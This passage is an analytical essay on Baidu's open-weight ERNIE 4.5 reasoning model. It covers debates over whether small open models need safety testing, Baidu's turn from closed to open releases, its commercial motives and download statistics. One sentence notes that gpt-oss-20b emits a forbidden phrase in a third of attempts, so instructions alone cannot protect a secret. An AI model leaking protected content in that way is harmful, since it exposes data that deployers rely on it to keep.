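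A test like this is expensive, and there is a serious argument that a small model doesn't need it. If equally capable models are already available, another one gives an attacker little extra help. OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss-120b, saying that other open models scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. Baidu's model is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b and came out after similar models from OpenAI and Alibaba, so it probably adds very little to the risk of a biological or chemical attack.

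A weakness of the argument is that each release raises the level against which the next one looks harmless. OpenAI's own account illustrates this. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then added two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through. If every company reasons this way, open models can become dangerous without any single release seeming to matter. The comparison also requires someone to measure the models, and Baidu's card contributes no measurements.

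The argument also covers only the most serious misuse. A small model can still give a patient false medical advice or favor one group of job applicants over another, and it doesn't help the people affected that other models have the same faults.

A second reply is that safety is the job of whoever builds a product with the model. OpenAI partly accepts this. It calls its document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other companies will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe, and it says some will need to add safeguards. China's rules on generative AI also put most duties on whoever operates a service for the public.

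This is a good reason for a developer not to promise that every product built on its model will be safe, but product builders still need information about the model to do their part. A company that knows gpt-oss-20b outputs a forbidden phrase in a third of attempts will not rely on instructions alone to protect a secret. Companies that use Baidu's model have to discover such weaknesses themselves, each repeating work that Baidu could do once. Mitchell and colleagues listed software developers, and organizations deciding whether to adopt a model, among the people a card should serve. They also warned that a card is only as reliable as its author and recommended outside audits alongside it.

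The missing information also affects users of a later model. According to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Baidu built ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that also processes images, on top of this one. The newer model may have inherited biases or weaknesses from the text model, and its users cannot look up what those were.

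## Baidu's move from closed models to open weights

Seventeen months before Baidu released ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking, its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, told his staff that open models mattered little.

### Robin Li's case for closed models

Li argued for closed models in an internal speech on 11 April 2024. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports his argument that most open models were small and that nobody had verified them at scale. He rejected the comparison with open-source software such as Linux, because users can't see how changes to a model's parameters affect its behavior. Meta encouraged outsiders to contribute to its Llama models, he said, but it was still the main developer. He also said closed models reasoned better and answered faster, which made them cheaper to use.

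Li's main argument was that a company needs money to attract computing power and talent, and that "being closed source allows us to make money" (quoted in TechNode, 2024).

Li's point about Llama was fair, and it applies equally to the weights Baidu later published. Without the training data and code, outsiders can do little to help build the next version.

Caixin Global (2024) reported that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, disputed the claim that open models were inferior. At the time, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were already developing open models, while Baidu offered toolkits for building on its closed ones.

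Li held his position for the rest of the year, though his emphasis changed somewhat. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that open and closed models were both useless without applications (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). In September, according to Sun (2024), he again called open models too inefficient.

### DeepSeek and the promise to open ERNIE 4.5

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that drew worldwide attention. Li softened his position within weeks. At a summit in Dubai in February, he said closed systems still had commercial value but open ones might spread AI faster, according to EqualOcean's *Robin Li Discusses Innovation at World Government Summit in Dubai*.

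He went further on an earnings call on 18 February, when an analyst asked why Baidu planned to open ERNIE 4.5. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5* (Li Dan, 2025) also quoted him as saying the decision reflected "deep confidence in our technology leadership".

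Baidu promised to open the ERNIE 4.5 models from 30 June, but first launched ERNIE 4.5 as a closed service on 16 March, together with its reasoning model X1. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu made both free for chatbot users several weeks earlier than planned. It also reported that Baidu had built DeepSeek's R1 into its search engine, so Baidu was using a rival's open model in its most important product before it had opened its own.

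On 30 June 2025 Baidu released ten ERNIE 4.5 models under the Apache License 2.0. They came in five sizes, from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, each in base and post-trained versions. The Decoder called the release a major reversal. In Baidu's results, the 300-billion-parameter base model beat DeepSeek's V3 base model on 22 of 28 benchmarks. Baidu published no comparison with R1 or other leading reasoning models, and it did not release X1.

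### What Baidu opened and what it kept closed

The September 2025 model is a small reasoning version of one of those ten. Baidu released it for developers to download on the same day that it announced X1.1, a more advanced reasoning model available only as a service. Baidu has divided many of its later releases in a similar way.

| General-purpose model | Baidu first offered it | Baidu published weights |
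|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| ERNIE X1 | 16 March 2025 | No |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking | 9 September 2025 | At launch |
| ERNIE X1.1 | 9 September 2025 | No |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking | November 2025 | At launch |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 13 November 2025 | No |
| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | No |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 |

ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking is the September model with about 7 billion parameters added for vision, as *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* explained. ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu (2025) announced the same month, is a single model that handles text, images, audio and video. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that it had about 2.4 trillion parameters, with less than 3% active at a time, and that Baidu had not published its weights.

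Few people could have run ERNIE 5.0 even if Baidu had released its weights. At two bytes each, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes, enough to fill sixty 80 GB GPUs. But another Chinese company, Moonshot, had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, so size alone doesn't explain why Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Investors evidently did not object to a closed model. Baidu's share price reached a four-year high when the company made ERNIE 5.0 generally available, according to The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it*.

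Baidu made ERNIE 5.1 by extracting a smaller model from 5.0, with a third of the total parameters and about half of the active ones, as CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026) reported. The smaller model still has roughly 800 billion parameters in total. Baidu's list of open collections on Hugging Face, shown beside its *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection from November 2026, has no entry for 5.0 or 5.1. It includes ERNIE-Image, an image model, and Unlimited-OCR, which reads text in images, both added after March 2026. Until that autumn, then, Baidu's open releases in 2026 were specialized models, and it sold its most capable general models as services.

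Baidu departed from this pattern in November 2026 with ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which has 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. On 5 November it published the base version, which had completed only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Baidu says in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) that it hopes to spare other developers the cost of that stage.

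The Preview version, which had further training for coding, agents and office work, came out as a paid cloud service six days later, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu released the model's weights 13 days after that, whereas it had waited 106 days to release those of ERNIE 4.5.

TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that the Apache License covers only the Preview. The base version has Baidu's own licence, according to the software directory TrustList (*ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base*, 2026). Developers can no longer assume that an open ERNIE model uses the Apache License.

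ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) presents the base release as Baidu's change of course, although it mentions that Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 the year before. The difference this time was that Baidu opened its latest general-purpose model almost immediately. Even so, 5.5 Flash is only about an eighth the size of ERNIE 5.0. AI companies often use the name "Flash" for the smaller, faster member of a family, so Baidu may yet make a larger 5.5 and keep it closed.

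Baidu still sells some new models only through its cloud platform, Qianfan. Caixin's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article on Baidu's results, describes two that Baidu offered there in November: a fast reasoning model designed for its search engine and a model that generates facial expressions for video. On 1 December Baidu open-sourced another specialized model, ERNIE Unlimited SVG, which turns images into editable vector graphics. It has about 3 billion parameters, according to AiSeek's news summary *Baidu open-sources ERNIE Unlimited SVG* (2026).

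### Why Baidu changed course

Pressure from competitors is the best-supported explanation for the move. Li was still criticizing open models in September 2024 but was praising them by February 2025. DeepSeek released R1 between those dates, and Li himself said Baidu had learned the value of open models from DeepSeek.

Alibaba's Qwen models probably mattered too, though Li's remarks on the call were about DeepSeek. Fortune wrote that first Qwen and then DeepSeek had gained more recognition among developers worldwide. Willison (2025) listed nine open models that three Chinese companies had released in July 2025 alone, six of them from Qwen. Baidu then introduced its September model in words that closely follow Qwen's card for a similar one, so it was clearly paying attention to Qwen. If Baidu mainly wanted developers to try the model, it makes sense that the card is mostly commands for running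 it.

Some people in the industry think Baidu changed too late. The Chinese magazine article *百度，站在十字路口* (李, 2026) quoted the head of model development at another company, who saw openness as a key reason for the industry's fast progress over the previous two years. The article also reported that Baidu's ERNIE app had dropped out of China's ten most popular AI apps by March 2026. The app's decline is weak evidence about open weights, because most chatbot users never download a model.

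Baidu also had a commercial reason to want wider adoption. A company that gives away a model can still rent out the computers that run it, which partly answers Li's old objection that only closed models make money. When Li explained the new policy in February 2025, Baidu's online marketing revenue had fallen 7% in the latest quarter, while its AI cloud revenue had risen 26%.

The cloud business has grown much faster since. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 94% from a year earlier to 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Revenue from outside customers who pay by the token on Qianfan rose 1,159%.

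These figures show why Baidu cares about its cloud, but not that open weights brought in the customers. The quarter ended before Baidu released ERNIE 5.5, and its flagship models had been closed for most of the preceding year. Shen Dou, who runs the cloud business, gave a different explanation on the earnings call. According to Caixin, he said some companies had moved AI from trials into their core business and now needed computing power regularly. Those companies can rent Baidu's machines to train or run any model, including a competitor's.

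Baidu's support for openness has limits. The company now says on its Hugging Face page that "true simplicity is rooted in open source". On 12 November 2026, a week after Baidu offered ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base as a starting point for other developers, Li described a problem with building on open models. He said Baidu's engineers had been keen to fine-tune them in the early days and got good results for a while, but the work ran into trouble when the models were upgraded. Yicai's *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (2026) reported this among the mistakes Li said Baidu had made.

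A third possible motive is to get more developers to use PaddlePaddle, Baidu's machine-learning framework. Baidu released the June models with two of its own tools, ERNIEKit for training and FastDeploy for running them. In September Baidu said that the PaddlePaddle and ERNIE "ecosystem" served 23.33 million developers and 760,000 enterprises. It is unclear how many of them use the framework regularly or run an ERNIE model on it.

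Downloads from Hugging Face suggest that few people there do. For the June models, Baidu published separate files for PaddlePaddle and for PyTorch. In March 2026 Baidu's collection page gave these download counts for the post-trained versions:

| Model | PyTorch files | PaddlePaddle files |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-0.3B | 7,950 | 52 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 21,000 | 45 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 59,300 | 19 |
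| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | 389 | 35 |

PaddlePaddle users in China may prefer to download from Baidu's AI Studio, in which case these numbers understate the framework's reach. But Baidu seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about developers elsewhere. On AI Studio, Baidu says it trained the September model with PaddlePaddle, but it released the model only as "Transformer-style" weights, "to align with the wider community". Baidu may have hoped that open models would draw developers to PaddlePaddle's format, but by September it was giving priority to spreading the model.

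### How many people use the September model

In March 2026, Hugging Face listed ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking with 772 likes since its release and 636 downloads over roughly the previous month. It had more likes than any other model in Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 collection, and almost five times as many as the earlier version that answers without long reasoning. But the earlier version had 33 times as many recent downloads. Many people apparently noticed the Thinking model when it came out, but few were still downloading it six months later.

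Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking is a fairly close comparison. It is also an open reasoning model with 3 billion active parameters, though it has 80 billion in total. Qwen's page on Hugging Face listed 43,900 downloads for it, about 69 times as many as for Baidu's model, but only 503 likes.

The date of the Qwen count is uncertain, and download counts can change a lot. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, had 464,000 downloads in one count from Qwen and 1.62 million in another. Even if the count for the Qwen reasoning model were too high by the same factor, that model would still have about 20 times as many downloads as Baidu's.

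Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts them separately for each copy of a model, so Baidu's count of 636 excludes downloads of the compressed versions that Unsloth made for smaller computers. It also excludes downloads from AI Studio and GitCode. Some copies would add little to the total, such as a user's backup on Hugging Face that had four downloads in a month.

Hosted use is harder to estimate because a hosting company can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers, none of whom appear in the download count. At least two companies, Haimaker.ai and Featherless, have offered the model this way. Featherless lists it as "Cold", which usually means that no server is keeping it loaded, so demand there was probably low. The download count can also overstate the number of users, because automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.
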